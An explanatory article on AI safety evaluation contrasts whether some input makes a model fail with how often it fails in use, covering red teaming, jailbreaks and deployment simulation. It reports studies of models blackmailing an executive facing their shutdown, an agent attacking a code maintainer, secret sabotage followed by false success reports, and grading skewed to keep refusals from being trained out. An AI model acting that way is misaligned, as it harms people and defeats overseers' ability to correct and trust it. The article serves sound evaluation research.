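# Existence and Prevalence of Failures as Targets of AI Safety Evaluation

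## Two questions about a model's failures

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests whether the model produces harmful or otherwise unwanted output, and under what conditions. Such output might be a recipe for a nerve agent, a reply that encourages a suicidal user, or a coding agent's deletion of somebody's database. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. Government bodies, universities and private testing firms run them too. Evaluators write down a criterion of harm or misbehaviour, and any output that meets it is a *failure*.

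Whether any input makes a model fail is a different question from how often the model fails when people use it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes pre-release tests as serving both purposes. The tests put the model under stress in situations that ordinary traffic would almost never contain, and they also help estimate how often the model will misbehave after release. Prompts chosen for their difficulty suit the stress test but distort the estimate.

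The usual way to investigate the existence question is *red teaming*, a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. Red teams can adapt their inputs to the system they are testing, which is not possible with a fixed list of questions. But their findings depend a good deal on who is searching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools as factors that can change the outcome, and warns that a team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

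### What a test consists of

Every test of this kind has a generator, a model and a judge.

The *generator* is the source of the inputs: a person, a fixed list, or another model instructed to write them. An input is everything the model is given when it answers, including the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the user's last message.

A language model's answer to an input depends partly on chance. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them. The same model can therefore refuse a request once and comply with it the next time, so each input has a probability distribution over answers. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the software spreads its draws across tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most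 probable token, which removes the randomness.

The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, so every measured failure depends on some judge's decision. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion it stands in for. The paper treats the judge as an often highly imperfect substitute for an imagined "oracle" that applies the criterion perfectly.

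In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) formalize this setup with a fixed distribution of inputs, an output that may vary from run to run, and a function that returns 1 if the output contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The output can be the full log of an agent's session, including every tool it used, so the same setup covers both agents and chatbots.

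### Elicitation probability, prevalence and existence

Hold one input $x$ fixed and let the model answer it again and again. The share of answers that fail settles down to a number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, call this number the *elicitation probability* of the input:

$$p(x) = \Pr[\text{the judge marks the model's answer to } x \text{ as a failure}].$$

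Both questions about failures are questions about $p$. They differ in what they do with it.

*Prevalence* is the average of $p(x)$ over a stated distribution of use $D$, with each input weighted by how often it turns up:

$$\text{prevalence} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)].$$

Prevalence is the share of the model's responses that are failures when the inputs come from $D$. If the temperature is zero, $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and prevalence is the share of inputs that fail. Wu and Hilton (2024) work with this simpler case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

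A model has a prevalence of failure only relative to a stated distribution. Williams and colleagues drew on ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, API traffic, chats with file attachments and several other kinds of traffic, and they say their rates best describe the slice that remained. Kaur (2026) makes the point more generally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arguing that a harm rate depends on the model, the way of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling together. A change in any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

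An *existence claim* says that at least one input in a stated set $S$ has an elicitation probability above a stated threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_{x \in S} p(x) > \tau.$$

People often make such claims without specifying either the set or the threshold, as in "the model can be made to explain how to build a bomb". Claims like this convey almost no information.

If the threshold $\tau$ is 0, nearly every model has nearly every failure, because a randomly sampled model may give almost any output with some tiny probability. For example, if a harmful answer is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one in a hundred after the tokens before it, the whole answer has a probability of $10^{-400}$. That is above zero, but nobody will ever see such an answer. Some outputs do have zero probability because developers often use truncation sampling, which *Closing the Curious Case of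 Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes as keeping a subset of the tokens at each step and setting the probability of the rest to zero.

The threshold for how often a request must draw a harmful answer to count as a failure also makes a large difference at probabilities that people can observe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small models with safety training. They used no *jailbreaks*, which are inputs built to get a model to answer what its safeguards should block. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, at temperature zero, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Between the same two conditions, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B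 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

Some of those rare hits could be the judge's mistakes, since the judge was a language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request, about 63% of requests would have at least one false hit. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo had any hit, so if the judge's errors were spread evenly across requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's harmless answers. The judge's error rate may differ between models, so the same limit can't be assumed for Llama.

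An existence claim depends on the set $S$ as much as on the threshold. Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times, keeping the meaning. When the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated an elicitation probability of about one in a million for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. For one rewording, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. At a threshold of one in ten, an existence claim about this request is false if $S$ contains only the original wording and true if it includes the rewordings.

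If $S$ is every possible string of text, the claim is almost automatically true, because an input may already contain the harmful passage, followed by a request to repeat it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves a more serious version of this. Within its theoretical framework, any behaviour a model shows with non-zero probability has prompts that trigger it, with a probability that grows as the prompt gets longer. This is a reason to expect determined attackers to have some success. But it doesn't help distinguish a careful developer's model from a careless one's, because the theorem covers both as long as neither developer has removed the behaviour entirely.

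Evaluators need a principled way to bound $S$, and the natural one is a *threat model*, a statement of who attacks and with what aims, access and resources. They can then make claims that one test could support and a later test could overturn, such as "Some message that a member of the public could write in an afternoon, without access to the model's internals, gets a usable answer at least half the time."

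### Two models with the same prevalence

Prevalence is a mean of $p$, while existence concerns its maximum. A maximum is never below the mean, so if the prevalence is one in a thousand, the model fails at least one time in a thousand on some input in use. The share of use that falls on inputs with $p(x)$ above $\tau$, which Jones and colleagues call the *behaviour frequency*, can't exceed the prevalence divided by $\tau$. Within those limits the two quantities can differ widely, and prevalence can be close to zero even when the model always fails on some input.

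Imagine two models, with the same users. The *diffuse* model fails once in a million times on every input, whatever anyone types. The *concentrated* model always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest. The prevalence of failure is the same for both:

$$\underbrace{1 \times 10^{-6}}_{\text{diffuse}} \;=\; \underbrace{10^{-6} \times 1 + (1 - 10^{-6}) \times 0}_{\text{concentrated}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

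If the threshold is one half and $S$ is everything the users type, the existence claim is true of the concentrated model and false of the diffuse one, because no input makes the diffuse model fail reliably.

A tester cannot tell these models apart by drawing inputs at random from ordinary use, taking one answer to each and counting the failures. However large the sample, each answer has the same one-in-a-million chance of being a failure under either model. The tester can see the difference only by retrying an input that failed, because the concentrated model will fail on it every time, while the diffuse model almost certainly won't fail again.

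The difference matters greatly to an attacker. An attacker who has found the concentrated model's bad input can use it at will and share it with others. If that input's share of traffic then rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, prevalence rises a thousandfold with no change to the model. Wu and Hilton worry that very rare bad inputs can become much more likely when the distribution of inputs shifts, especially when an adversary causes the shift. The diffuse model's prevalence stays at one in a million whatever its users do, so an attacker needs about a million attempts per failure on average.

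The diffuse model can still be harmful. Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances. They found that the chance of at least one harmful output across many queries could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability, because small chances add up.

Real models fall between these two, and a model can move along that range while its average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average chance of success on a single try stayed near 0.2 except at the highest settings. But the elicitation probabilities spread out as the temperature rose. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others moved from effectively zero to slightly above it. As a result, the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries went up.

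### An invented assistant

Now take a single model with round numbers. An invented assistant serves 10 million conversations a day. One conversation in 1,000 touches a dangerous subject, which makes 10,000 a day, and one in 10,000 of those goes wrong. The assistant therefore produces one failure a day. (For simplicity, count each conversation as one input with one response.)

A red team has also tested the model. The team's prompts succeed 40% of the time, and an expert needs seven hours to find a *universal* jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests.

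These figures are consistent because they measure different things. The prevalence of failure is one in 10 million over all conversations and one in 10,000 over conversations on dangerous subjects. The red team's 40% is an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a judge marks as successful. It is four million times the overall prevalence because the red team chose inputs to make the model fail, and it would change with different attackers or more tries. The seven hours measure the work it takes to establish an existence claim.

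The mixture is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are rates of risky *subjects*, like the invented assistant's one in 1,000, and don't measure how often the model answers badly. OpenAI published scores for the answers on hard cases. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the updated model gave disallowed output on 16.6% of test cases about violent wrongdoing and on 3.2% of violence prompts that used a known jailbreak. The two sets used different prompts, and OpenAI had built the test cases around conversations that its earlier models handled badly, which helps explain why the rate was lower with the jailbreak. The company warns that such error rates are "not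 representative of average production traffic".

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has results comparable to the expert's seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI's testers needed rose from minutes for one generation of models to several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase.

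One could truthfully describe the hypothetical assistant as failing once in 10 million conversations, giving way to 40% of attacks, or resisting an expert attacker for seven hours. Whoever decides whether to release it wants to know which of these numbers describes its safety, and the definitions alone aren't enough to determine that.

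## Does any harmful input exist?

The argument for judging a model by whether any harmful input exists is that some users look for inputs that make it fail and share what they find. For the gravest harms, such as a nerve-agent attack, one success is enough. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore not reassuring, because the danger comes from people who deliberately look for failures.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes a similar view of safety research as a whole. Most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, but the paper argues that safety research has to demonstrate what a system "cannot be made to do". It compares safety research to the certification of aircraft electronics and medical devices, where a strong average isn't enough. By that standard, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a benchmark score of 99.9%.

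### What attackers do with a failure

People search for failures, sometimes just for fun. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, collected cases of people fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that classifies photos by whether they contain a hot dog. A traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume both fooled it. The users seem to have had no expertise in machine learning and no access to the app's internals. People search harder when money is at stake. Spammers design images to get adverts past automatic filters, and people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop or re-film the picture to evade copyright detectors.

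The hot-dog photos are also evidence that people share attacks, since Gilmer and colleagues found them by searching Twitter for the app's hashtag. Sharing gives a skilled person's discovery to people who could never have made it themselves. But it also lets the developer see the attack, collect examples of it and train the next model to resist it, so someone planning a chemical attack has good reason to keep a working jailbreak private. If nobody shares, the argument still applies to attackers who can find the input on their own, but there are fewer of them.

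The case for testing whether any harmful input exists depends mostly on the claim that one success is enough to cause the harm, which is true of fewer harms than it may seem. It is true when a coding agent deletes the only copy of a company's database. But someone who gets a recipe for a nerve agent still has to obtain the materials and carry out the steps, and will probably come back with questions, each of which has to get past the safeguards too. A single instance of rude language or mediocre medical advice hardly matters, and the harm depends on how many people receive it.

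A low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence about what one determined person could do with the model. It is some evidence about accidents, such as a bad reply to a suicidal user who wasn't attacking the model. A developer who worries mainly about attackers also needs some idea of how many there are, because defences have drawbacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an undefended image classifier and one hardened against attack, which was less accurate on normal images. The hardened classifier was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

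### If the answer is always yes

A test that every model fails can't help anyone choose between models. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, so checking whether a harmful input exists looks like such a test.

One remedy is to require more than the existence of a harmful input. OpenAI (2026) does this in the rules of its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting failures. One category covers text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent, for example by tricking it into leaking the user's private data. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time. This is still an existence claim, but the success threshold and the restriction to third-party text mean that it can be true of one product and false of another.

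Knowing that every model fails on some input can also help whoever designs the system around the model. Perhaps the most common real-world example in the research that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed is an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. They point out that the attacker could just knock the sign over. Signs also blow down in the wind, and some junctions that ought to have one don't. The car therefore has to cope with a missed stop sign whichever classifier it uses. Similarly, if a skilled attacker can get past any model's refusals, a developer shouldn't rely on refusals alone to prevent a catastrophe. This is a strong reason to add filters, monitoring and account bans, though it gives no reason to prefer one model over another.

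### Inputs that no attacker would need

An existence claim can also be true but irrelevant, because nobody would bother to use the input that proves it. This was a widespread problem in research on image classifiers. After researchers discovered that a change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture, many papers proposed defences. Most used the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly, within a limit set by a mathematical measure of distance. The defence scores well if the classifier still labels the altered images correctly.

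Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that allow an attacker to make only small changes to a given input. They looked for a real attacker who had to obey these rules and could not find a compelling example. Real attackers choose their own starting point and change as much as they like. Spammers make their images from scratch, and people who stream pirated boxing matches can crop the picture because their viewers don't mind.

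The rules also obscured simpler attacks. In the *test set attack*, as Gilmer and colleagues call it, the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. This works against any classifier with a non-zero error rate, and many of the published defences had raised that rate, which made the attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence for recognising handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under its own rules. It failed completely when they altered only the background around each digit. When they instead drew a line across the image at a random angle, they needed a median of six tries to find an error.

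For language models, the equivalent of the test set attack is to make a harmful request in plain language and repeat it. This worked for most of the requests that Angell and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B. A red team that reports only unusual inputs may therefore prove that a failure exists but miss the simpler method an attacker would use.

This objection is a reason to choose the set of inputs with a real attacker in mind, and doesn't show that existence is the wrong target. A dissent by Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, helps with that choice. The main text suggests that a classifier with errors across a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that volume is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and work on many models. An attacker with a simple procedure can find errors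 that make up a tiny share of all inputs. The paper cites a classifier trained on artificial data that was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs, but whose errors an adversary could still find reliably.

### Forbidden output and useful output

Red teams usually stop when the model produces something it shouldn't. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that this leaves out whether anyone could do more harm with the output than without it. They propose measuring that directly, with a ratio they call *harmful capability uplift*:

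$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}.$$

The people without the model may use search engines and any other common tool. Since it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a weapon, both groups work on a harmless task that needs similar skills. Suppose 5% of novices complete the task without the model and 6% complete it with a jailbroken one. Then $U$ is 1.2, even if the jailbreak worked every time. If nobody can do the task without the model and some people can with it, $U$ is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as grounds for the highest level of scrutiny.

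OpenAI's bounty rules similarly exclude jailbreaks that only return information easily found with a search engine. The company runs separate, private campaigns for biological risks.

The objection is sound for information, but it doesn't apply to every failure. An agent that deletes a database does the damage itself, as does a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user. Vaccaro and colleagues also say that large uplift studies can take months, so nobody can run one for each jailbreak. In practice, evaluators have to treat a successful jailbreak as a sign that uplift is worth investigating.

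### What one failure proves

If a tester records a harmful output together with everything that led to it, the record proves that the system can produce that output under those conditions. Any claim that the model never does so is then false, however many later tests it passes. A test that finds no harmful output does not prove that the model can't produce one.

A tester who finds a failure has shown that it occurs under particular conditions, which retellings tend to omit. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from AISI, gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. The card described the model pretending to be blind while trying to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. People have often repeated the story as evidence that AI systems deceive, but they seldom mention that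 a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher steered the model towards the lie.

Repeating the run helps show whether a failure was a fluke. Summerfield and colleagues compare a single observation to seeing a tennis player call an opponent's good serve out. The player may be a cheat or may have made one mistake, and an observer would need to see more calls to know which. For a language model, repeated runs on the same input also give an estimate of the elicitation probability. If 11 of 20 runs produce the failure, a standard 95% confidence interval for that probability is about 34% to 74%, which is imprecise but rules out a fluke.

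Running one input repeatedly can't show how often the failure occurs on other inputs, so that has to be investigated separately. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic identified three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems, and later a fourth that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

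Four in 481 million transcripts is not a meaningful failure rate, because this failure could not have happened in most of them. All the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests with accidental internet access, and only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to warrant a closer look.

The break-ins alone also don't show whether the cause was a badly built test, a careless model, or some of each. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

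A developer can start fixing a failure without knowing how often it occurs. If the fix is easy and the harm is serious, the developer should make it whether the failure would have happened ten times a year or never. Frequency matters more for deciding which of many failures to fix first. But the developer does need to know the cause, because a fix for one input may not prevent the same failure on similar inputs.

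### The blackmail experiment

The best-known failure of this kind comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. Co-author Benjamin Wright told VentureBeat that the term refers to AI models that "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals". The researchers gave a model a job at an invented company and access to the company's email. In one version, they instructed the model to pursue the goal of serving American interests. The model learned from the emails that the company was about to decommission it, and that Kyle, the executive responsible, was having an affair.

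In tests, many models tried to blackmail a man by threatening to expose him. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. VentureBeat gave a range of 65% to 96% for models from the major companies. The researchers also built a deliberately extreme scenario in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

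A rate of 96% sounds like a prevalence, but it is an elicitation probability. Call the scenario $x_0$. What it adds to the prevalence of blackmail in real use is

$$D(x_0) \times p(x_0),$$

where $D(x_0)$ is the share of real use that looks like the scenario. The experiment measured $p(x_0)$ and contains no information about $D(x_0)$. If one agent session in a thousand looked like this, Claude Opus 4 would attempt blackmail about once in a thousand sessions from this source alone. If one in a billion did, it would be about once in a billion. The headline figure is 96% in both cases.

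The rate also doesn't carry over to similar scenarios, because details change it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Anthropic, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a related scenario where it had the chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario without giving the model a goal. A specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. Telling it that the mailbox belonged to a live corporate account made no clear difference. Of the facts and goals tested, only a goal that put results above ethics raised the rate, and only when it was in the developer's standing instructions.

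### The dispute over constructed scenarios

Summerfield and colleagues think that much research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, repeats the mistakes of 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers lived with their animals and collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. This research effort collapsed when Herb Terrace recorded and tallied every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see.

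The blackmail study is one of their examples. They grant that it shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but argue that it reveals "relatively little about their propensity to do so", or about how common such behaviour would be in the real world. They note that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They also suspect that a frightening story makes ordinary behaviour look sinister. Nobody would see a threat to humanity in a model that wavered between two desserts because it had instructions to recommend one and information that the other was better.

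They are right about prevalence, for the reason the formula gives, but their complaint about anecdotes fits the TaskRabbit story much better than it fits this study. Models from five companies resorted to blackmail in most of the runs, so this was not a slip like the tennis player's. The pressure in the scenario doesn't count against an existence claim, as long as the claim mentions the pressure. The 13 runs with Qwen suggest that a model may resort to blackmail even without a goal to protect, although that model had unusual training.

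It is harder to say what the behaviour means. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, whose villainy on stage doesn't predict how they will behave at home. Kutasov and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools. They think the model therefore treated the company inbox as the opening of a dramatic story, and continued the story using what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. If they are right, "scheming" may overstate what the model was doing. But an agent that mistook a real inbox for a story would still send a real email, which would harm Kyle just as much.

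*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the blackmail study's lead author, argues that demonstrations like this one are useful as early warnings. Once researchers can point to a concrete failure, it argues, developers can measure similar ones and build safeguards before they give agents more authority. The paper also cites something close to a real instance. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One incident doesn't establish prevalence either, but it shows that coercion by an agent can happen outside a laboratory.

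### After the repair

Anthropic treated the blackmail as a fault to fix. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test.

How a developer gets the failure rate on a test to zero can affect how the model behaves outside the test. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas much like the test, using only answers in which the AI behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over blackmail and two similar scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also included ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users ask for advice about their *own* ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on the test and gave better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

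Two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were trained on dilemmas resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The researchers think that training directly on the test is likely to remove the tested behaviour without fixing the underlying problem. They also warn that a score of 0% on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues report that even on the original scenario, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

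A scenario loses its value for finding failures once it is published. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication in which models refused to blackmail when using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios. In one, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected, without success, to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw its consent to training. They ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, for example by swapping in a file of zeros and then reporting that the experiment had gone well. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in one run. The other ten models never interfered covertly in their 200 runs, though many of them intervened openly without permission.

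Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these numbers, because they developed the scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model may have scored low only because nobody looked for a version that would make it fail. Existence results can be used to compare models only if researchers searched equally hard for failures in each.

Another of their experiments includes the kind of control condition that critics say such studies lack. They asked models to grade transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction, so "non-compliant" was always the correct label. When told that transcripts labeled "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that transcripts labeled "compliant" would be used for this instead, it gave the wrong label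 3.3% of the time. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. An invented scenario can therefore establish a cause, although the 74.4% figure doesn't measure how often real grading goes wrong.

Writing more scenarios doesn't establish how often failures occur in practice. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) used 5,874 scenarios to test what models would do with dangerous capabilities, and found that models under pressure frequently chose high-risk tools. The benchmark covers far more situations than a test based on one company's inbox. But its average depends on how often the researchers included each kind of situation, and only records of real use can show how often each kind arises.

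## How often do failures occur in ordinary use?

The argument for measuring prevalence is that a model's total harm depends on how often each failure occurs and how bad it is. Suppose a model gives $N$ responses in a year. If failures of kind $i$ make up a share $r_i$ of those responses, and each one does harm $h_i$ on average, the expected harm for the year is

$$N \sum_i r_i h_i.$$

For example, Williams and colleagues measured failure rates for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, shortly after its release. They found disallowed sexual content in 110.2 of every 100,000 responses, and unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7. The sexual content was about 30 times as common, so it did more total harm unless one unsafe response about self-harm or suicide is at least 30 times as harmful as one response with disallowed sexual content. Most people would probably say it is. This comparison requires both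 rates, which a red team wouldn't have if it had only found examples of the two failures.

### Testing software by using it

Software engineers debated a similar choice in the 1990s. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared two ways of testing a program. In *debug testing*, the tester looks for inputs that are likely to make the program fail. In *operational testing*, the tester draws inputs at random from the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs the program will receive in use, and waits for failures. Only a small minority of companies used operational testing. The Cleanroom development method largely gave up debug testing, and one critic complained that this led to "false confidence".

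Earlier researchers judged a testing method by its chance of exposing at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead asked how often the program would fail in use after the testers fixed everything they found.

They divide the inputs that make a program fail into groups, where one fix removes one group. A user's input falls into group $i$ with probability $q_i$, and a debug tester's input falls into it with probability $d_i$. A group survives $T$ tests only if every test misses it. The expected failure rate in use is therefore

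$$\sum_i q_i (1-d_i)^T$$

after debug testing, and

$$\sum_i q_i (1-q_i)^T$$

after operational testing.

Fixing a group lowers the failure rate by $q_i$, no matter how hard the group was to find, so finding more bugs does not necessarily make a product more reliable. Suppose one bug affects one use in 1,000, and a hundred other bugs each affect one use in 10 million. A debug tester who finds and fixes all hundred rare bugs lowers the failure rate from 0.101% to 0.1%. An operational tester who runs 3,000 tests will probably find only one bug, but has a 95% chance of finding the one that causes almost all the failures. Frankl and colleagues call the first tester's situation the "debugger's nightmare", because the work seems to be going well but barely improves reliability.

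A tester who is good at finding bugs can be less likely to reach a reliability target than one who samples from ordinary use. In one of the paper's examples, a program has one bug that affects 1% of uses and five that affect 0.1% each. To get the failure rate from 1.5% down to 1%, testers must fix either the common bug or all five rare ones. With six tests, a debug tester who is certain to find four of the rare bugs reaches the target 2% of the time. An operational tester, who draws tests from ordinary use and usually finds nothing, reaches it 5.8% of the time. The debug tester still leaves a lower failure rate on average, 1.09% against 1.44%.

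Debug testing is clearly better when the tester knows where the common bugs are. It is also the only practical way to find bugs so rare that random use would almost never trigger them. But even when it finds bugs, it can't measure how reliable the program has become, because $d_i$ has no fixed relation to $q_i$.

Red teaming is a kind of debug testing, and prevalence is the failure rate under an operational profile, so most of this carries over to language models. The exception is Frankl and colleagues' assumption that a fix never creates new failures, because retraining a language model can change its answer to any prompt. Williams and colleagues found that from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, help with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses, while disallowed sexual content involving minors rose from 2.4 to 9.4. A developer therefore has to measure the rates again for each new model,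 and would like to do so before release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Operational testing needs a sample of what users will do. A company with a popular chatbot doesn't have that, but it does have records of what users did last month. Williams and colleagues use these records in a method they call *deployment simulation*, which has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
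2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle the grading instructions for each kind, and count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

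The forecast is thus the average of the new model's elicitation probability over the old model's traffic.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. It tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate and extremism, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking.

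The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They revised these forecasts after the release using an improved simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's system cards report scores on *Challenging Prompts*, a set of conversations from real use, built around cases that existing models handled badly. Because of that selection, the scores are not failure rates in production, although OpenAI also calls the set its Production Benchmarks. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model produced disallowed output in 29.7% of the test conversations about gore.

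This card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) both repeat the company's 2025 warning that such error rates don't represent average traffic. The Astra card also warns against treating its scores for users under 18 as estimates of how often those failures occur.

Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4 support the warning. On Challenging Prompts, the model failed on 16.9% of the conversations about graphic violence and 6.7% of the sexual ones. But in real use, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence. The model failed on none of the test conversations about non-violent crime, yet it gave unacceptable help with such crimes in 11.4 of every 100,000 real responses.

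Scores like these could still be useful if they rose and fell with the real rates. Williams and colleagues checked this in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of these, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, they got it right in 20 and 16, respectively.

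Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the scores couldn't predict whether the real rate would rise or fall, and the researchers counted these ties as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation is right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10, a much smaller lead. But the ties are a real weakness, because a test that no model fails is useless for comparing models, and the real rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

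The researchers also turned the Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts of GPT-5.4's actual rates, using the relation between scores and rates in three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate than these forecasts for six of the nine kinds of content, and on average ($p = 0.047$). They don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they had to correct an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

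### Assuming that nothing changes

Deployment simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one, which takes much less work. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but slightly worse on average, and a test for improvement found no evidence of one ($p = 0.66$).

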